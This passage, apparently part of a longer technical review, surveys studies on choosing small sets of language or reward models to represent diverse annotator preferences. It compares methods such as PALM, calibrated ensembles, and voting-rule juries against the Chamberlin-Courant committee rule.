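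The random questions in Lu and Boutilier's tests come closest to data of this kind, since nobody chose the pairs for their usefulness. But the program asked each person to compare 25 of the 45 possible pairs of sushi, whereas many people who compare models online vote only once or twice.

Some of the original data did contain unseen options. Netflix users had rated only a small part of the catalogue. In a second sushi survey, which *Achieving Fully Proportional Representation* also used, 5,000 people each ranked ten of 100 kinds. In both cases the researchers filled in the gaps before running any elections, because their algorithms needed complete rankings.

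A simple, direct test could start with the 5,000 complete sushi rankings and keep only each voter's order of two or three kinds chosen at random. A researcher could then use these partial rankings to choose a committee under each scoring convention and by minimax regret, and score those committees and a random one on the complete rankings. Repeating this with more kinds per voter would show how many each person has to rank before the rule does better than chance.

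## Experiments with language models

No published study seems to have applied the Chamberlin-Courant rule to reward models or language models, with either complete or partial rankings from annotators. The work closest in subject, by Halpern and colleagues on reducing many rankings to a few, is theoretical. The evidence from language models is therefore indirect and comes from experiments that build or choose small sets of models by other criteria, and from one study that estimates how much people gain from a model that suits them.

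### Grouping annotators and protecting the worst-off

*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) describes an early two-stage method for training a language model to serve several groups of annotators, which Chakraborty and colleagues used in 2024. The first stage uses the expectation-maximisation algorithm to find the groups and learn a reward model for each. The algorithm alternates between estimating which reward model best fits each annotator's choices and retraining each reward model on the annotators it fits. The second stage trains a single language model to maximise the utility of the worst-off group.

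The first stage resembles the Chamberlin-Courant rule. If each annotator belongs wholly to the best-fitting group, the algorithm looks for the set W of k reward models that maximises

Σᵢ max { log P(i's choices under r) : r in W }

where P is the probability that the Bradley-Terry formula, using the scores from reward model r, gives to the choices annotator i made. Each annotator counts only through the member that suits them best, as in the rule. The method also works with sparse comparisons, since it needs no convention for responses that an annotator never saw.

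Unlike the Chamberlin-Courant rule, this objective measures how well a reward model predicts someone's past choices. A reward model can predict these well without producing a language model that the person would rank first. The objective also gives more weight to people who answered more questions, because each comparison adds a term to the sum. Unless the developer averages the terms for each person, an annotator with a hundred comparisons counts roughly ten times as much as one with ten.

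The second stage departs from the Chamberlin-Courant rule by returning to one model for everybody. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* itself aims for "population-proportional alignment", in which a group's influence depends on its size, not on how badly off it is.

Other researchers gave up fixed groups. Halpern and colleagues object that a person's preferences shift with context, and that very fine groups may have too little data to train on. Their calibrated ensembles don't use annotator identities at all. Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, describes a method that keeps the identities but drops the groups. A developer learns a small number of basic reward functions that everyone shares, then describes each annotator by how much weight they put on each function. Freedman cites a finding by Shenfeld and colleagues that ten comparisons can be enough to estimate a new person's weights.

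### A few models for every weighting of the same rewards

*Many Preferences, Few Policies* (Kim, Moondra and colleagues, 2026) shows how a developer can choose a set of models without asking any annotators, if preferences are weights on known rewards. The paper represents each person by weights, adding up to one, on a fixed list of reward functions such as brevity and helpfulness. A model's value to that person is the weighted sum of its average rewards, minus a penalty for differing from the original model. The paper's algorithm, PALM, finds a small set of models that includes a near-optimal one for every possible weighting.

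PALM works in three steps:

1. **Grid.** It picks a finite set of weightings to stand for all the others. Even spacing works badly near the edges. With steps of 0.1, someone who puts 5% of the weight on brevity may get a model trained for 10%, which is twice as much. Steps proportional to the weight avoid this but become extremely fine near zero. PALM therefore uses proportional steps down to a cutoff and treats everything below it more coarsely.
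2. **Lazy search.** It trains a model for one grid point at a time, and skips any point that an existing model already serves well enough.
3. **Pruning.** It removes models that the others make redundant.

The search needs a way to check that a model is good enough for a weighting without training the best model for it. One way is to calculate an upper bound on the best model's value. A model's value to someone halfway between two weightings is the average of its values at those two, so it can't exceed the average of the best possible values at those two. Suppose the best possible value is 10 for someone who cares only about brevity and 10 for someone who cares only about helpfulness. Then no model can be worth more than 10 to someone who weights them equally. If an existing model is worth 9.6 to that person and the tolerance is 5%, the model is good enough, and PALM moves on to other weightings.

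The table shows the largest set that Kim and colleagues report for each of their four tasks.

| Task | Rewards | Grid points | Models obtained | Models kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLVR-GSM | Brevity and helpfulness | 13 | 6 to 13 | 3 |
| Safety Alignment | Quality and safety | 25 | 8 | 4 |
| Helpful Assistants | Helpfulness, harmlessness and humour | 61 | 14 | 6 |
| HelpSteer | Four of 19 qualities | 14,911 | 11 or 12 | 5 |

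These sets are far smaller than the theory requires. The proof limits the number of models to

d × (2 + (6/μ) × log(1/α))^(d−1)

where d is the number of rewards, and μ and α set the tolerances. With two rewards and both settings at 0.1, the limit is about 280 models.

Kim and colleagues compared PALM with sets of models of the same size, built from evenly spaced or random weightings. They measured each set's worst loss over a sample of new weightings, relative to a model made for each weighting. In percentage terms, PALM did best or about as well as the best alternative in every comparison, but in absolute terms it did worse than an alternative a few times, when the sets were small.

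PALM had an advantage here because it could try 14 models and keep six, while the alternatives tried only six. Kim and colleagues therefore also ran the search and pruning on an evenly spaced grid, which used a similar number of models. The grid generally did worse than PALM, as did replacing the pruning step with ordinary clustering.

Evenly spacing the reward weights can waste a place in the set on a near-duplicate model. For example, when asked whether it is wrong to kill rabbits for fun, the model with equal weights on the two rewards gave almost the same answer as a model at one extreme. PALM's third model, with weights of about 0.70 and 0.30, gave a different answer from both extremes. Anyone assembling a pool of candidate models to represent annotators should likewise check that the models behave differently, since different training settings don't guarantee it.

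The HelpSteer set also did well when Kim and colleagues tested it on weightings of all 19 qualities, and its worst loss rose only moderately. The qualities overlap, so four of them capture much of the variation. But the experiments used small models, with three to seven billion parameters, and in two of the four tasks the "models" were the same trained models run with different text-generation settings.

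### The worst case and the sum over annotators

PALM protects every weighting equally, whether a million people hold it or none. The Chamberlin-Courant rule counts the people. Suppose three models have these scores:

- The brief model scores 10 for brevity and 2 for helpfulness.
- The balanced model scores 7 for each.
- The thorough model scores 2 for brevity and 10 for helpfulness.

Of 100 annotators, 90 weight helpfulness and brevity equally, six care only about helpfulness, and four care only about brevity. Two of the three models can be chosen. In the table, a loss is the difference between an annotator's best model of the three and their best model of the chosen two.

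| Pair | Largest loss at any weighting | Total loss for the 100 annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Brief and thorough | 1 | 90 |
| Brief and balanced | 3 | 18 |
| Balanced and thorough | 3 | 12 |

A worst-case standard selects the brief and thorough models, which leaves out the favourite of 90 people. A sum over annotators selects the balanced and thorough models, but each of the four people who care only about brevity loses 3 points. Borda scores give the same choice as the sum.

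The pruning step is closer to the approval version of the rule. If each grid point were an annotator who approved every model within the tolerance, PALM would be searching for the smallest set that includes an approved model for every annotator. The approval version instead fixes the number of models and maximizes the number of annotators who approve at least one of them. A developer who knew how many annotators were near each grid point could therefore skip the pruning and apply the Chamberlin-Courant rule to the models the search had found.

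Asking annotators directly would also make partial rankings less of a problem. The search for the Helpful Assistants task produced 14 models, and the final set had six. An annotator can rank six models completely with at most ten well-chosen comparisons. It would also bring in preferences that the rewards leave out. If none of the rewards measures respect for a user's religion, no weighting of them can represent people who care about it.

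### Matching how annotators split

Halpern and colleagues train their calibrated ensembles on people's judgments. For each pair of responses, they compare the weighted share of reward models that prefer one response with the share of annotators who prefer it. They measure failure by the average squared difference between the two shares.

A small set of reward functions can closely match the share of annotators who prefer each response. If k annotators are drawn at random and their reward functions are weighted equally, the expected squared error on a pair of responses is p(1 − p)/k, where p is the share of all annotators who prefer one of them. This is at most 1/(4k), so some set of 25 reward functions has an average squared error of 0.01 or less, equivalent to a typical gap of ten percentage points. The number of reward functions needed for a given accuracy doesn't depend on the number of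 annotators.

Finding a perfectly calibrated set is NP-hard even with one prompt and exact shares, so Halpern and colleagues build their set one reward model at a time. They train the first model on the observed shares and each later one on the remaining error, so each new model concentrates on the pairs the earlier models got most wrong. After each addition, they adjust all the weights.

They tested this on four datasets that keep several opinions on each pair.

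| Dataset | Pairs | Opinions per pair | Average size of the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 9,413 | 4.0 | 63% |
| PersonalLLM | 263,256 | 10 | 76% |
| HelpSteer2 | 21,000 | 3.5 | 74% |
| Reddit TL;DR | 3,217 | 7.6 | 84% |

The opinions in PersonalLLM come from models' scores, and the rest come from people.

Halpern and colleagues trained up to eight reward models per dataset, all starting from Llama 3 8B. Their benchmark was the best possible single reward model that has to pick one response from every pair. If 75% of annotators prefer one response, such a model has a squared error of at least 0.25², or 0.0625. Sets of two to four reward models beat this benchmark on new prompts in all four datasets, and the improvement levelled off at about six.

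The benchmark is demanding in one way, because it uses the majority's actual choice on every test pair. But a single Bradley-Terry model can also predict a 75% split, so the result doesn't show that several reward models predict disagreement better than one. The advantage of having several is that each can be used to train a separate language model with a consistent point of view.

The reward models differed from one another. Halpern and colleagues had them rank 100 responses to each of 50 prompts, and the rankings were least alike on the three larger datasets and most alike on Reddit TL;DR, which covers only summaries. But a set of reward models can differ, and match how annotators split on every comparison, without representing individual annotators well.

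In the second six-model population from Haghtalab and colleagues' example, an alphabetical ranking with 60% of the weight and its reverse with 40% match every pairwise share exactly, but nobody holds the reverse ranking. The top models of these two rankings, *a* and *f*, together score 36 points for every ten people under the Chamberlin-Courant rule. The best pair, *a* and *b*, scores 47, and a random pair averages 36.7. So a perfectly calibrated set can give individuals slightly worse representatives than a random pair does on average.

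The other paper by Halpern and colleagues adds a reason to build new reward models instead of choosing among those fitted to individual annotators. In one of its examples, four annotators rank six options, and a developer must summarise them with two rankings. Every pair of annotators shares some pattern that the other two lack. For instance, only the first two put option 3 first. If the developer keeps any two of the four rankings, the summary loses the pattern shared by the other two annotators, who are half the population. The developer can avoid this by writing new rankings.

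### A simulated leaderboard

Haghtalab and colleagues tested whether a standard leaderboard leaves large groups without a model near the top. They took the 20 highest-ranked language models and the 20 largest categories of prompt from a public LMArena dataset, and used the votes in each category to calculate a Bradley-Terry ranking of the models. They then simulated users whose rankings scatter around these 20 rankings, with larger categories contributing more users.

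The amount of scatter depends on the dispersion φ of the Mallows model. The middle column, calculated from the Mallows formula, gives the share of simulated users whose favourite is the top model in their category.

| Dispersion | Favourite matches the category's | Unstable sets from the standard ranking |
|---|---|---|
| φ = 0.1 | 90% | Top four and top five |
| φ = 0.5 | 50% | Top five |
| φ = 0.9 | 11% | None |

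The limit for local stability is a quarter of users for a top four and a fifth for a top five. Both ranking methods that Haghtalab and colleagues propose gave stable sets of every size at all three dispersions. The method without a strong theoretical guarantee did slightly better.

Only the central rankings and the sizes of the categories come from real votes. The groups are prompt categories, so each simulated user is in effect someone who only writes code or only asks for stories. Each central ranking pools everyone who voted in its category, which hides any lasting disagreement among them. The simulation therefore shows that differences between tasks could make a leaderboard unstable, but not how often people with different values go without a suitable model.

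In another test, with invented groups and 20 candidates, Haghtalab and colleagues picked the top model from each group's central ranking. This worked well for tight groups but became unstable at φ = 0.9, when few members shared their group's favourite. A developer who clusters annotators and builds one model for each cluster could have the same problem.

The Chamberlin-Courant rule would be easy to add to both tests, because the simulated users have complete rankings and choosing five of 20 models means checking only 15,504 committees. A researcher could then hide parts of the rankings and measure how much worse the chosen committee gets.

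### A jury that elects one answer

Freedman's Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment (APA) uses personalised reward models as a jury. A language model writes several answers, each juror's reward model ranks them, and a voting rule picks the one the user sees. When values change, the developer collects comparisons from new people and estimates their weights on the basic reward functions, without relearning the functions themselves.

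The experiment uses invented annotators from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries. Each has weights on six moral concerns: care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity. Freedman set the typical weights by hand. Three-quarters of the 16th-century annotators are traditionalists, and 70% of the 21st-century ones are progressives.

APA handles partial rankings with a method that a committee rule could also use. It estimates each juror's weights from comparisons on one set of questions (20 in the examples Freedman shows), then uses those weights to rank answers the juror has never seen. The predicted rankings agreed with the juror's true weights on the order of 86% to 91% of pairs, which means about four to six wrong pairs out of 45 for ten answers.

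Real annotators would probably be harder to predict than the simulated ones, whose preferences depended on exactly the six features that the reward models used. Freedman specified those features in advance. Still, predicting a person's ranking from what is known about them is likely to be better than putting every unseen option last. A developer could test the predictions by hiding some of each annotator's comparisons.

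Freedman drew 200 random juries of 30 for each combination of jury type and question. The table shows which answer won most often, identified by its number. If a century has two numbers, the voting rules disagreed.

| Question | 16th century | 20th century | 21st century | Mixed jury, plurality or instant runoff | Mixed jury, Borda or Copeland |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender equality | 6 | 8 | 3 | 6 | 8 |
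| Marriage | 4 | 6 | 9 or 1 | 4 | 6 |
| Witchcraft | 3 | 3 | 9 or 4 | 3 | 3 |

The voting rule mattered more for juries that mixed centuries. All four rules agreed in seven of the nine cases with jurors from one century, but in only one of the three with mixed juries. On gender equality and marriage, the rules that start from first choices picked the 16th-century jury's answer, while the others picked the 20th-century jury's. With only three questions, the experiment illustrates the problem but doesn't measure how often it occurs.

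The 21st-century jury's answer was never the mixed jury's usual winner, although a third of the mixed jury came from that century. A committee of several answers could avoid this kind of result. On gender equality, a committee of answers 3, 6 and 8 would include each century's usual winner. If the system has to give everyone the same answer, some group will be disappointed whichever rule it uses.

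Freedman chose instant runoff as the main voting rule because near-duplicate answers don't affect its result, and language models often write several similar answers to one prompt. Near-duplicates can change the result of the Borda version of Chamberlin-Courant.

Freedman also considers how long to keep old jurors. If the population's values move by at most δ in each period, keeping jurors from the last ω periods adds at most (ω − 1)δ/2 to the distance between the jury's values and the population's. Dropping jurors sooner reduces that error but leaves a smaller, less reliable sample. Developers would face the same choice with old rankings when updating a committee of models.

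### What one model per user is worth

A menu of models is useful only if people gain from having one that suits them. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (Fradkin, Si and Zervas, 2026) estimates this gain from 115,396 votes on LMArena. Its statistical model explains each vote by the prompt, the user's tastes, the accuracy of the two responses as judged by an AI model, which models wrote them, and 13 features of each response, such as length and tables. The paper then simulates users with tastes drawn from the estimated range and chooses responses for them from ten language models.

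The baseline is always Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the ten models for the average user. Gains are in log-odds, so a gain of 0.24 raises the new response's chance of winning from 50% to 56%.

| Basis for the choice | Responses generated per request | Win rate | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model per user, tastes known | 1 | 55% | 0.24 |
| One model per user, tastes learned from 40 votes | 1 | 53% | 0.14 |
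| One model per user, tastes learned from 10 votes | 1 | 51% | 0.05 |
| Prompt alone | 1 | 50% | 0.01 |
| Prompt and known tastes | 1 | 56% | 0.33 |
| Prompt and tastes learned from 40 votes | 1 | 54% | 0.20 |
| All ten responses, for the average user | 10 | 53% | 0.24 |
| All ten responses, with known tastes | 10 | 65% | 0.80 |

For 53% of users, the best single model was not Gemini. Giving every user their best model won only 55% of comparisons with Gemini, counting users who keep Gemini as ties. Those who switch would therefore prefer the new model's response about 59% of the time. A Chamberlin-Courant committee of three of these models could win no more than 55% on average, because each user would choose from three models instead of ten.

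This gain is small, but with one response per request, choosing by prompt alone gained almost nothing. Fradkin and colleagues found that a response's qualities are hard to predict before a model writes it. The differences in value between one model's answers to the same prompt were about as large as the differences between models that a prompt-based router is meant to exploit. But a user's tastes apply to a model's average behaviour over many prompts, which is easier to learn.

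Much larger gains require generating ten responses and choosing one based on the user's tastes. Some of that gain comes from having more responses to choose from. When the router knew the user, ten responses from Gemini alone gained 0.55, compared with about 0.8 for one response from each of ten models. Using different models helped only when the router knew the user; otherwise, ten Gemini responses did slightly better.

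These are predictions from estimated preferences, and no new people judged the chosen responses. Fradkin and colleagues also treated every vote as if it came from a different person, so they can't tell lasting differences between people from changes in one person's mood or needs. If much of the variation is temporary, the gain from assigning each user a permanent model would be smaller than the gain in the table, though users who could switch models at any time would lose less of it.

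With accuracy held fixed, people differed most over presentation, specifically links, emoji and tables. An estimated 46% dislike emoji, and 42% prefer a response without a table. The router that had access to users' tastes chose models with lower benchmark scores, averaging 63 compared with 70 for Gemini. This is another reason to require every candidate to meet the same standard of accuracy.

The developers of the ten models didn't design them to suit different groups, so a pool designed for that purpose might do better. Fradkin and colleagues also tried giving Gemini up to four plain instructions based on a user's tastes, such as keeping answers concise. In a test with 100 prompts, the instructed model beat ordinary Gemini 68% of the time, compared with 65% for choosing among all ten models' responses. Combining instructions with a choice of six models raised the win rate to 77%.

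Each list of instructions is in effect a short behaviour profile, which is far easier to create than a new model. A developer could write a few dozen profiles, have annotators rank some of them, and use the Chamberlin-Courant rule to select three. The average gain would be smaller than with a profile for each person, and users would have to be matched well to profiles, because responses written for one user gave other users no benefit on average. Links accounted for 42% of the gain from instructions, but a link raises a response's score in the statistical model whether or not it works. When links were given no value, instructions won 61% of the time and choosing among ten responses won 64%.
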